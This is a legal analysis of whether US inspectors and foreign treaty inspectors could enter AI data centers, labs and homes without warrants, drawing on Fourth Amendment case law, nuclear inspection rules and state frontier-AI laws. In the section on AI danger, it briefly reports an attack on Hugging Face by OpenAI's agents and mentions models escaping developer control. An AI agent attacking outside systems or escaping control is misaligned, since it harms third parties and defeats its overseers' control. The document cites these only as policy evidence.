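A short treaty deadline is not an emergency in that sense. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Missouri argued that police should never need a warrant to test a drunk driver's blood, because the alcohol disappears with time. The Supreme Court rejected that general rule and told courts to consider the circumstances of each case, including how quickly police could get a warrant by telephone or email. Two hours may well be enough to get one. In the kennel case, Kansas officials could get a search warrant in 15 minutes, and federal officials could draft most of the affidavit for a nuclear inspection before the inspectors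 arrived.

Under the special needs doctrine, courts allow some searches without a warrant or individual suspicion if the searches serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would be impracticable. A court then weighs the government's need against the intrusion. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Skinner* to uphold the railroad tests. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), the Second Circuit applied it to uphold random bag searches that police had introduced in the New York subway to deter bombings.

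Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons clearly goes beyond ordinary law enforcement. But subway passengers could avoid the search by leaving, whereas an owner cannot move a building. A complementary access can also last much longer than the officers' brief look into bags. *Patel* is a bigger obstacle, because the Court assumed there that hotel inspections served a special need and still required the city to offer precompliance review. The government would have to explain why two hours was too short for any review.

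The government's best argument for a nuclear site is probably that the industry is closely regulated. Justice Marshall's remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* supports this argument. Operators of civilian reactors need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules require them to admit its inspectors and to give resident inspectors much the same access as employees have.

The two-hour rule also fits the conditions in *Burger* fairly well. The government has a substantial interest in making safeguards credible, and surprise helps inspectors detect the movement of material. Under the Protocol, the rule applies only when inspectors are already on the site for another reason, and the Protocol limits what they may do there. An owner could object that the Protocol sets no maximum number of such visits and that foreign inspectors differ from NRC inspectors. The government could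 answer that American plants on the list of eligible facilities have been open to IAEA inspection since 1980.

None of this helps much at a private location with no nuclear license. The two-hour rule does not apply there because it covers only a "site," which under the Protocol is the area the United States has marked out around a nuclear facility.

### The Commerce Department's rules

An executive order of February 2008 authorizes the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute warrants for locations that the Commerce Department regulates, such as uranium mines and makers of some nuclear equipment. BIS, the department's bureau that also handles chemical inspections, hosts the inspectors at those locations. The NRC handles visits to its own licensees, according to its *Additional Protocol* question-and-answer page.

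Under the BIS rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complementary Access* (2008), the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice. The rules do not provide for two-hour entry. BIS passes the notice on as soon as it can, and the location then has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS "will seek" an administrative warrant, although the statute says only that the government "may" do so. BIS therefore has at most 20 hours to get the warrant before the inspectors are due, far less than the five days available under the chemical treaty and close to what officials would have under the November 2025 AI draft.

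The rules let the IAEA enter locations outside the US declaration only if the US government agrees to its request. If access is impossible, BIS may ask a neighboring location for consent or try to answer the IAEA's question by other means. A challenge inspection under the AI draft would be much less flexible, because the host must open the specific site that another country suspects.

During a visit, the leader of the American host team decides which areas the inspectors may view, after consulting the company. Inspectors may not take away a document, photograph or sample without the host team's consent. The leader can also give inspectors access to records that the rules normally exclude, such as pricing data, if that is necessary and appropriate for the purpose of the visit. Inspectors need the same permission to see research data, unless the location has reported the data on one of two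 declaration forms.

To protect its secrets, the company may brief the inspectors for up to an hour and propose a plan for the visit. It can also ask the United States to negotiate an arrangement with the IAEA for managed access at that location. As under the chemical act, the company keeps its right to refuse consent even with such an arrangement. The inspectors' findings go to the US government, and BIS passes them to the company as far as practicable.

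### Limits on environmental sampling

Inspectors can learn much more by sampling the dust in a room than by walking through it. Particles picked up by wiping a surface with a cloth may reveal whether someone enriched uranium nearby, even years earlier.

The United States accepted sampling in principle but restricted it heavily. It told the IAEA in 2002 that it would not allow sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. BIS will not seek access for sampling at a particular location until the President has reported to Congress a decision to permit it. The same condition applies to wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or plants across a region to look for signs of nuclear work. For wide-area sampling, the IAEA's board must also approve the method and procedures, and the IAEA must consult the United States.

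These limits protect military secrets more than private property. They apply in addition to the warrant, which must still list what inspectors may seize. They also give Congress a way to treat an unusually revealing inspection technique separately from an ordinary visit.

### How often inspectors have come

The IAEA has had little reason to use its rights in the United States. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, from 1993 until at least 2004 the agency conducted only inspections that the United States had asked for, to check material no longer needed for defense. The administration told the committee that it did not expect the IAEA to "waste scarce resources" in a nuclear weapon state. An IAEA official said the agency's verification budget was smaller than the Vienna police department's budget.

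According to the NRC, the list of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection had included more than 265 of its licensees by 2012, but the IAEA had selected only four of them for safeguards at that time. These figures cover ordinary safeguards, not complementary access under the Protocol. No published court decision appears to interpret section 8123, and there seems to be no public record of a warrant under it. The act is a useful model for drafting legislation, but it provides little evidence about how companies or judges would react to an unwelcome visit.

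An AI treaty would probably produce more disputes, because the United States would be one of the main countries inspected and Chinese inspectors would consider visits to American data centers worth the resources.

### A version for the Virginia data center

Congress could adapt the main clauses of the nuclear act for AI as follows:

> Before each visit, the agency shall give every company that controls part of the site written notice of the purpose, the basis for selection, the planned activities, the timing and the inspectors' names. If notice would endanger records, the agency may first obtain a warrant and deliver the notice on arrival. Each company may refuse entry to the part it controls, for any reason or no reason, and refusal is not an offense unless a judge has issued a warrant. A judge shall promptly issue an administrative warrant after finding, from sworn facts, that the agency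 selected the site by its published random draw. The judge shall also issue one after finding probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that the site's chip register or usage reports are false or incomplete and that the site contains evidence of this. Inspectors may count chips, read serial numbers and examine the usage logs that support the company's reports, but they may not examine other research data or customers' data. A company that willfully obstructs a visit under a warrant shall pay a civil penalty for each day of obstruction.

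Suppose the random draw selects the Virginia site, and at 9 a.m. on Monday the agency sends notice of a visit 24 hours later. By 1 p.m., the owner has consented but the AI lab has refused. The agency therefore needs a warrant only for the lab's half of the building. An official swears that the draw selected the site and attaches the list, and a magistrate has until the next morning to check both. The first two clauses require separate notice and consent because the nuclear act, like the chemical act, does not make clear whose consent officials need in a shared building.

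The third clause would also help with the Ohio warehouse. Under a copy of the chemical act, officials would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime by hiding 5,000 chips. Under the third clause, they would need probable cause only of a false or missing registration, and Congress would not have to make unregistered chips a crime. But the clause would cover an undeclared building only if Congress extended the wording to places that should have registered. Officials would still need more evidence than China's unexplained accusation.

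A penalty of $25,000 a day would hardly influence a lab with about $3.3 billion worth of chips at stake. That total assumes 107,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the price implied by the November 2025 draft's figures. Congress could tie the penalty to the value of the chips, although a court might find a very large penalty excessive. A court order to admit the inspectors, enforced through contempt, might be more effective.

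Copying the two-hour notice rule for AI labs would have little value, because a chip count does not need such short notice and two hours would still give the lab time to delete its usage logs.

Managed access would need changes too. The American list of managed-access measures includes logging off computers and turning off devices that display data, but inspectors at a data center may need the computers to learn how the company used its chips. Nuclear inspectors can still measure a plant's uranium with the screens off. Measures such as covering a whiteboard in the lab's offices would protect secrets without affecting a chip count.

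The exclusion of research data causes the greatest difficulty. The fourth clause borrows from the BIS rules by opening only the research data behind the company's reports. A usage log that records how many chips ran and for how long could sometimes settle whether a training run broke the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations. At the speed the draft assumes, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 20,000 chips ran for 10 hours, the most they could have performed is

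20,000 × 36,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

That is below the cap, so the inspectors would not need to see any code.

If 100,000 chips ran for six hours, they could perform at most about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the cap. But chips rarely run at full speed during training. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would use about 8.6 × 10²³ operations and stay within the cap. No one could tell from the log alone which figure was right. If the lab used all of its 107,000 chips, this uncertainty would arise for any run longer than about 2.6 hours.

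The lab could resolve the question by disclosing more about the model. For many language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, the model is trained on. But the lab may regard the parameter and token counts as trade secrets, and inspectors might have to read its training code to confirm them. An American official could check the code and tell the inspectors only whether the run was within the cap. China would then have to trust that official, and on-site inspection is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

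## Whether data centers and AI labs are closely regulated

The best way for Congress to let inspectors into AI facilities without consent or a warrant would be to persuade courts that AI is a closely regulated industry. As of December 2026, courts would probably disagree, because no American law appears to require a license to train an AI model or to give officials a regular right to enter training sites. A federal licensing law could change that for the largest sites, though the government would still have to explain why it could not get a warrant.

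### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that it intended "to create more transparency". Developers do not need the state's permission to train a model.

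New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, including registration with state regulators, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. New York lawmakers first passed an audit requirement too, but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

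Illinois went furthest with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2027, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement mainly covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The act does not let officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

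From 2028, these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. State officials who ask for the auditor's report may get a redacted copy. If a developer skips the audit, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but no section authorizes officials to enter a lab.

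Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, two 2025 bills would have regulated AI auditing and certification. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state. Neither bill appears to have become law, and neither would have sent officials into labs. In Virginia, the site of the example data center, a new law requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would work (DLA Piper, 2026).

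States regulate the data centers themselves for other reasons. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) describes rules on electricity rates, water use, zoning and foreign ownership. Texas requires large power users to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. A requirement to report water use gives an operator little reason to expect that an inspector will count its chips.

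### Federal law and chip exports

The federal government regulates advanced chips mainly when they leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces strict export controls on them, according to King & Spalding's *Navigating Enforcement Risks Facing Data Centers*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. A company that buys chips and runs them in Virginia for American customers generally needs no export license.

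Among existing laws, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest to authorizing inspections of AI chips. It lets Commerce Department officials inspect the records of people subject to the act and search export-controlled items. But its purpose is to prevent illegal exports, and it sets no schedule or limits for visits to data centers. A court would be unlikely to read it as permission to enter any building that contains advanced chips.

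Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, noted on December 2. Several bills would regulate frontier developers much more heavily than the states do:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).
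- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- The bill that Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and procedures for reviewing models.

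The Sanders and Casar bill is the closest to a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers instead of developers. The commentator amuseonx writes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a verifier. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill, so its terms may change.

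| Law in December 2026 | License to operate | Rules on operations | Government entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | None | Safety framework and incident reports | None apparent |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration only | Similar to California's | None apparent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual disclosure and fee | Similar, plus private audits from 2028 | None |
| Chip export controls | For exports only | Limits on buyers and destinations | Records and controlled items |
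| State data center rules | Ordinary permits | Power, water and location | None specific to AI |

### Why AI would not qualify today

A government lawyer could compare Illinois's law with the junkyard law in *Burger*. Vehicle dismantlers in New York had to register, pay a fee and keep records, and the Supreme Court considered that enough to make their industry closely regulated. Large AI developers in Illinois will have to do much the same, and they must also follow their own published safety frameworks.

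But junkyard operators had to show their records to the police on demand, whereas Illinois lets AI developers keep trade secrets even from the state. A company that reads the Illinois act would expect an audit by a private auditor it has hired, under security rules it has set, and would have no reason to expect officials to arrive unannounced. *Patel* also makes it harder than it was in 1987 to use registration and general business rules to show that an industry is closely regulated.

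Three states are far fewer than the 38 in *Burger*, and even the nine in the Tenth Circuit's 2024 kennel case did little to help Kansas. None of the three AI laws appears to provide for government inspections.

The laws also cover different businesses than a treaty would. Illinois regulates companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in the November 2025 draft agreement. If the owner of the Virginia data center trains no models, the Illinois act would not apply to it, but treaty inspectors would still count its chips.

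Legal scholars have hardly examined this question. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio 2024) discusses an international body that would verify how companies use AI chips. It considers who the verifiers would be and whether collecting information would violate privacy or property interests, but does not discuss warrants or closely regulated industries. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) analyzes the Fourth Amendment in detail, but focuses on cloud customers whose providers must report on them. No published article appears to apply *Burger* to AI inspections.

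### How Congress could try to qualify AI

The argument for a warrantless inspection law would have four steps:

1. An industry can become closely regulated through the extent of its regulation, even if the regulation is new.
2. Congress can require a license for large AI training runs and regulate how companies carry them out.
3. Anyone who then takes a license knows that inspectors will come.
4. Congress can design the inspections to meet *Burger*'s three conditions.

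The remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* supports the claim about new regulation. But the case concerned quarries, and later courts have still given weight to an industry's history of regulation. The government could reply with the Tenth Circuit's view that a serious new danger can make up for a missing history, though that court did not have to decide the point.

Congress's power to license training is easier to defend. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines model licensing under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It concludes that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms or model outputs but does not rule out regulation. Developers would still have a right to fair procedures, so the law should define when a company gains a legal interest in a model that the government can't take away without a hearing. A license application for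 a training run might list the number of chips, the expected number of operations and the tests the company will perform.

Notice is the hardest step to defend. If the law authorizing warrantless inspections could also provide the notice, Congress could abolish the warrant requirement for any business. The Supreme Court rejected that circular reasoning in *Patel*.

The government's best reply is to rely on the other rules in the licensing law. Suppose Congress required companies to keep large clusters in registered halls, record every training run, protect model weights from theft and test models before using them. Those rules would serve a purpose even without inspectors, and they would change how the business operates, as the mine safety rules did. A court could then ask whether a reasonable operator would expect inspections even without the inspection clause. The government's case would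 be stronger if American officials had already inspected licensed sites for several years under warrants or by consent. The government could not cite that history if inspections began on the treaty's first day.

Existing companies could object that they never chose to enter a licensed business. Wisconsin's quarry operators could have made the same complaint, since many quarries predated the federal rules that covered them. But an AI company could argue that it had invested billions of dollars relying on earlier law. The government would have a better answer if the license applied only to training runs that started after the law took effect, because the company could then choose whether to start one.

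### Whether AI is dangerous enough

After *Patel*, the government would also need evidence that large AI training is a serious danger to the public. The Illinois act illustrates the risks legislators have in mind. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control.

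An AI company would answer that a data center is not dangerous in the way a mine is. The computation itself does not injure people nearby, and any harm from a model comes later and usually depends on how someone uses it. The evidence for the worst outcomes also consists largely of forecasts, which experts dispute.

The best reply comes from firearms regulation, which shows that the harm does not have to occur at the inspected site. A rifle in a dealer's storeroom is harmless until someone uses it, yet *Biswell* allowed warrantless inspections to keep guns from dangerous buyers, and *Patel* counted firearms dealing among the industries that pose a clear risk. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would also help the government show that the danger is not speculative, although a breach of computer systems is far less serious than a mass-casualty attack.

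The argument depends on the threshold Congress sets. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Congress could plausibly call that group dangerous. But the draft agreement's threshold of 16 chips would also cover hospitals, film studios and universities that use AI chips for ordinary work. A court could treat these institutions as a separate industry, as the Fifth Circuit did with charter boats, and decide that the danger from frontier models doesn't justify inspecting their facilities.

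### How long it takes to hide something

*Burger* also requires that warrantless inspections be necessary. The government would argue that a company could hide violations while officials sought a warrant. Whether it could depends on how long each kind of concealment takes compared with getting a warrant.

Published figures for AI sites are hard to find, so the estimates below rest partly on assumptions. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms. The assumptions are that two people with a lift need 30 minutes to disconnect and remove one server, and that a large site can keep 50 such crews working around the clock. The estimated times do not include loading trucks.

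| Task | Time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the Virginia lab's 107,000 chips | 5.6 days | Calculated for 50 crews |
| Remove 5,000 unregistered chips | 6.3 hours | Calculated for 50 crews |
| Remove 24 chips from a small server room | 90 minutes | Calculated for one crew |
| Stop a training run | A few minutes | Assumed |
| Delete usage logs | A few minutes | Assumed, if no copies exist elsewhere |
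| Get a simple warrant electronically | 5 to 15 minutes | Reported in Utah and Kansas |
| Get a warrant for a site chosen by lottery | 2 to 4 hours | Assumed |
| Get a warrant based on specific evidence | Up to a day | Assumed |

The Utah figure comes from Chief Justice Roberts's separate opinion in *McNeely*, which described judges issuing electronic warrants for blood tests in as little as five minutes. A warrant for an AI inspection would take longer because the judge would have more to read. But if the agency prepares its affidavit in advance, a judge who only has to check a lottery result could probably act within a few hours.

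No company could hide a large, declared cluster in that time. The lab's 107,000 chips fill 13,375 servers, which weigh about 1,740 metric tons, or roughly 87 truckloads of 20 tons each. A company might instead try to remove 5,000 unregistered chips from among the registered ones, which would take 50 crews about six hours. Officials with a lottery warrant could arrive before they finished. Officials who needed a full day might arrive too late, but they could watch the gates in the meantime, where five truckloads of servers would be easy to see.

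Records are much easier to hide. An engineer in California could stop a training run in Virginia and delete its logs within minutes of an inspector being refused entry, and guarding the building would not prevent this. Police can sometimes secure a place while they seek a warrant, as in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), where officers kept a man from entering his home unaccompanied for about two hours. But they had probable cause to believe that he would destroy drugs inside, and inspectors on a routine visit have no such evidence.

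For most AI inspections, the speed of concealment is a reason to get a warrant early and does not show that officials need to go without one. If officials get a warrant ex parte before they contact the company, its staff first learn of the visit when inspectors arrive, just as they would in a warrantless inspection. The time needed to get a warrant matters only if officials announce the visit or ask for consent first, and Congress can decide whether they must.

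The treaty's timetable could further weaken the government's case. The November 2025 draft gives a host state 24 hours' notice of a challenge inspection. If the company learned of the request when the government did, it could delete its logs in that time whether or not the law required a warrant. If the government kept the request secret, it could use the 24 hours to apply for a warrant.

The government's best reply is that the Supreme Court has not always examined necessity this closely. In *Dewey*, it accepted Congress's judgment that a warrant requirement could hinder surprise visits to mines. In *Burger*, Justice Blackmun did not calculate how long officers would have needed to get a warrant. A court might defer in the same way to a law based on hearings about concealment at AI sites. *Patel* and the kennel decisions suggest, however, that courts now want more evidence, and the government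 would have little evidence if it had never tried warrants.

Frequent inspections could strengthen the argument that getting warrants is too burdensome. In the earlier example of 24 routine visits a year, officials would need at most 24 warrants. If inspectors visited each of 120 sites every week, they would need up to 6,240 a year. A judge who reviewed that many nearly identical applications would probably stop reading them carefully.

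Companies could also point to ways to check compliance with fewer visits. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that companies that supply computing power should have legal duties in AI regulation. If a cloud company had to keep independent copies of its usage records, a lab that rented its chips could not destroy the evidence by deleting the lab's own records. China might distrust records kept by an American company. That would be a reason to inspect the records on site, but it would not explain why inspectors could not bring a warrant.

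### Whether the law could control foreign inspectors

To meet *Burger*'s last condition, Congress would have to limit inspectors' discretion, as it did in the mine safety law. It could allow four visits a year to each licensed site, on business days, with access only to the rooms that contain the chips and the usage records the license requires.

An owner would object that these limits might not bind a foreign inspector in practice, because American officials cannot discipline him. The inspector may also know what his government most wants to learn about a particular lab. He could glance at a whiteboard and learn how the lab's engineers had solved a problem, and a court could not later undo that disclosure.

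Congress could let an American official decide which rooms and records the inspector sees, as the BIS rules do for nuclear inspections. This would satisfy an American court better than a promise from the treaty body. But some visits would still need a warrant unless the treaty's list of permitted activities were as narrow as the statute's.

An owner in a closely regulated industry might still ask for a hearing before facing a penalty, though *Burger* did not require one. In its brief in *Thompson v. Wilson*, which concerns GPS trackers on lobster boats, the Liberty Justice Center argues that the exception for closely regulated industries does not rule out such review. Congress could let a judge hear objections by telephone within an hour while the inspectors waited, though it would first have to require companies to preserve their logs automatically. Offering this hearing would make an inspection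 scheme easier to defend, but the scheme would lose much of its advantage over a warrant.

### Four kinds of premises

A large data center has the best chance of qualifying as closely regulated, but only under a new law. Today, inspectors would need consent or a warrant to enter the Virginia building. If Congress licensed large clusters, regulated their operation and fixed the number and scope of inspections, a court could plausibly uphold warrantless chip counts under *Dewey*. The government could still struggle to show that warrantless inspections are necessary, because chips are hard to move. Congress should also define the regulated industry as the operation of large clusters. If it licensed only AI training, the owner could argue that the half of the building serving ordinary cloud customers belonged to a different business, and inspectors could not enter that half to check.

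The exception is much harder to apply to the lab's offices in California. A licensing law could require the lab to keep certain training records there and show them to inspectors, as New York required junkyards to keep a police book. That would not justify letting inspectors walk through every room, where they would see unreleased research and staff who work on unrelated products. In the car-service appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that an administrative search is reasonable only if it is connected to the government's interest. On that view, inspectors could ask for the log of a licensed run but would need a better reason to read researchers' messages. The government should plan to get a warrant for the offices, or to subpoena specific records and let the lab challenge the subpoena in court.

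Small server rooms present the opposite problem, because their contents are easy to hide but pose little danger. Suppose three startups share 24 H100 chips in an office basement, which makes the chips a covered cluster under the November 2025 draft. One crew could remove the three servers in an hour and a half and take them away in a van. But at the speed the draft assumes, the chips would need about 16 months at full power to perform 10²⁴ operations. The startups may use them to edit video or design proteins, and all they have in common with a frontier lab is owning such chips. Treating every such room as part of a closely regulated industry would come close to the government's losing argument in *Barlow's* that all interstate businesses were closely regulated. Inspectors should get an administrative warrant before they arrive.

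A researcher's home should be outside the exception under any plausible AI law. The cases that created the exception concern business premises, and the Fourth Amendment protects homes most strongly. Logging in to the Virginia cluster from a laptop at home does not make the home a data center. Seventeen H100 chips would use about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home car charger, so someone could keep a covered cluster in a garage. The licensing law could then apply to the garage as a place of business, and courts have sometimes treated the business part of a home differently from the rest. But the government would be unwise to rely on the exception there, since Roland Camara also lived in rooms leased for a shop. If officials believed that the researcher was hiding an illegal training run and wanted to prosecute, they would need a criminal warrant.

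## Cameras, chip sensors and customer data

The draft AI agreement provides for both inspections to count chips and year-round monitoring of how companies use them, partly with cameras and sensors. These devices can record more than a visiting inspector would see, including information about cloud customers. Whether the government needs a warrant for them depends on where each device is and what it measures.

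### The draft's six monitoring methods

Article VII of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website lists six methods, and the treaty body's technical staff could add others. No court appears to have ruled on the use of any of them in a data center, so the answers in the table are predictions based on cases about other places.

| Method | Is it a search? | Whose interests it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
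| Resident inspectors | Yes | The company that controls each room |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Yes, inside the building | The same company, and its staff to a lesser degree |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Yes inside, usually not from outside | The equipment's owner, and customers if sensors read their data |
| Chip features | Probably for retrofits, uncertain for features built in before sale | The chip's owner and its users |
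| Declared workloads | Probably treated as a demand for records | The operator, and possibly its customers |
| Reruns of workloads | Yes | Whoever owns the code and data |

A resident inspector physically intrudes each time he enters a server hall. Federal criminal procedure offers a partial model for authorizing months of these entries. It lets a judge approve a tracking device for up to 45 days and extend the period for good cause. Congress could create a similar administrative order for AI sites. If there were 120 declared sites and each order lasted 45 days, judges would issue about 970 orders a year. At each renewal, they could ask whether the monitoring still needed to be so extensive.

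Cameras inside the building raise the same problem of duration, and what they can see also matters. A camera aimed at the server rack doors shows little beyond who opens them, while one that can read screens may capture trade secrets. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), the Seventh Circuit let the FBI hide cameras in apartments used by suspected bomb makers, but it held the warrants to standards borrowed from wiretap law. Visible cameras in a workplace are less intrusive, and employees who know about them would have a weaker claim than their employer.

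Electricity use shows roughly how many chips are active. Network traffic also indicates whether they are training a model or answering users' questions, because thousands of chips exchange results constantly during training, while chips answering questions mostly work in small groups. A sensor that records only the volume of traffic resembles the device in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which recorded the numbers a man dialed. The Supreme Court held that using that device was not a search. A sensor that copies the traffic is closer to the microphone in *Katz*. The comparison with *Smith* matters mainly for customers, because attaching either sensor to the lab's cables is a physical intrusion on the lab.

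Reruns are the most intrusive method. Inspectors would repeat part of a declared job on the treaty body's own hardware and compare the results. To check a training run, they might take two saved copies of the model's weights, along with the lab's code and training data, and repeat the training steps between the two copies. Random sampling would reduce how much the lab has to reveal. If 5 percent of the declared segments were false, checking 20 at random would catch at least one about 64 percent of the time, and checking 60 would do so about 95 percent. Even with sampling, a lab would object much less if the reruns took place on a sealed machine in Virginia that erased the data afterwards.

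Copying the weights might also be a seizure. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an officer did not seize stereo equipment by writing down its serial numbers, although he did search it by moving it to see them. But in *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that police seized a man's search history by copying it, because copying interfered with his possession of it. *Hicks* also affects chip counts, because an inspector authorized only to walk through the hall would need further authority to pull out a server and read its serial numbers.

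### Records and the chance to object

The government can sometimes get usage logs without a warrant. An administrative subpoena satisfies the Fourth Amendment if the company can obtain precompliance review.

In *Patel*, the police could demand a Los Angeles hotel's guest register without that review. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and the police could arrest him on the spot. Justice Sotomayor objected that he could not question the demand without taking that risk. Under the solution she described, officers could issue subpoenas themselves, on a simple form and without probable cause, and a neutral decision maker would hold a hearing only if the operator objected.

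A subpoena for the Virginia lab's logs could work as follows:

1. The agency demands the logs for March, limited to how many chips each job used and for how long.
2. The lab must preserve the logs immediately but does not yet have to hand them over.
3. Within five days, the lab either complies or asks a judge to cancel or narrow the demand.
4. The judge checks whether the agency has legal authority, whether the logs are relevant and whether the demand is specific enough.
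5. The lab faces a penalty only if the judge upholds the demand and the lab still refuses.

The judge's test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which lets an agency investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law. This suits treaty verification well, since inspectors on a routine check don't suspect anyone of a violation.

A subpoena normally covers records that already exist, but a duty to declare workloads would require a company to keep reporting. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. Justice Powell agreed but warned that a much broader duty would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. In 2019, a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have made home-rental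 sites such as Airbnb submit data on every local listing each month. He thought the companies would probably show that such a sweeping demand was unreasonable.

An AI statute would therefore be safer with a threshold, as in the banking rule. At the draft's assumed speed for an H100, reaching the approval threshold of 10²² operations would take

10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁷ chip-seconds, or about 2,800 chip-hours.

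A customer who used fewer chip-hours could not have reached that level at this provider, so the law could leave that customer out of the reports. Lu acknowledges that a customer can get around a threshold by splitting a large job into pieces that each fall below it.

The provider could challenge a demand for its own logs even if its customers had no rights in them. In *Patel*, the plaintiffs were the hotel operators, not their guests.

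### Carpenter, Chatrie and what customers can claim

Customers have more difficulty invoking the Fourth Amendment because of the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith*. If the doctrine covered everything on a cloud provider's servers, the government could get customers' files from the provider without this counting as a search of the customers.

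In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining at least seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed the details of his life, and that he had not truly shared them voluntarily because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

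The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 meters of the building. Google's Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes. Google provided anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google gave them the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

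The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, said that the amendment applies regardless of how much information the government obtains, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

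Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided whether business computing records have the same protection. A cloud customer could argue that its training data and code are documents it regards as its own. The government could answer that both decisions concern people's movements and the phones they carry everywhere. It could also point out that a company renting 2,000 chips negotiates a contract and could buy its own hardware. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but expects more protection for material that users treat as their own. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says there is serious doubt that the third-party doctrine still works for digital information.

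Even if customers win that argument, inspectors might not need a criminal warrant. In *Chatrie*, Kagan described the warrant requirement as a general rule for officials looking for evidence of a crime, which leaves room for administrative warrants. In *Carpenter*, the Court also expected subpoenas to suffice in most investigations, and it declined to consider collection methods involving foreign affairs or national security. Government lawyers defending a treaty would certainly cite that limit on the ruling, though counting an American company's chip-hours is quite different from spying on a foreign power.

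### Usage figures and encrypted content

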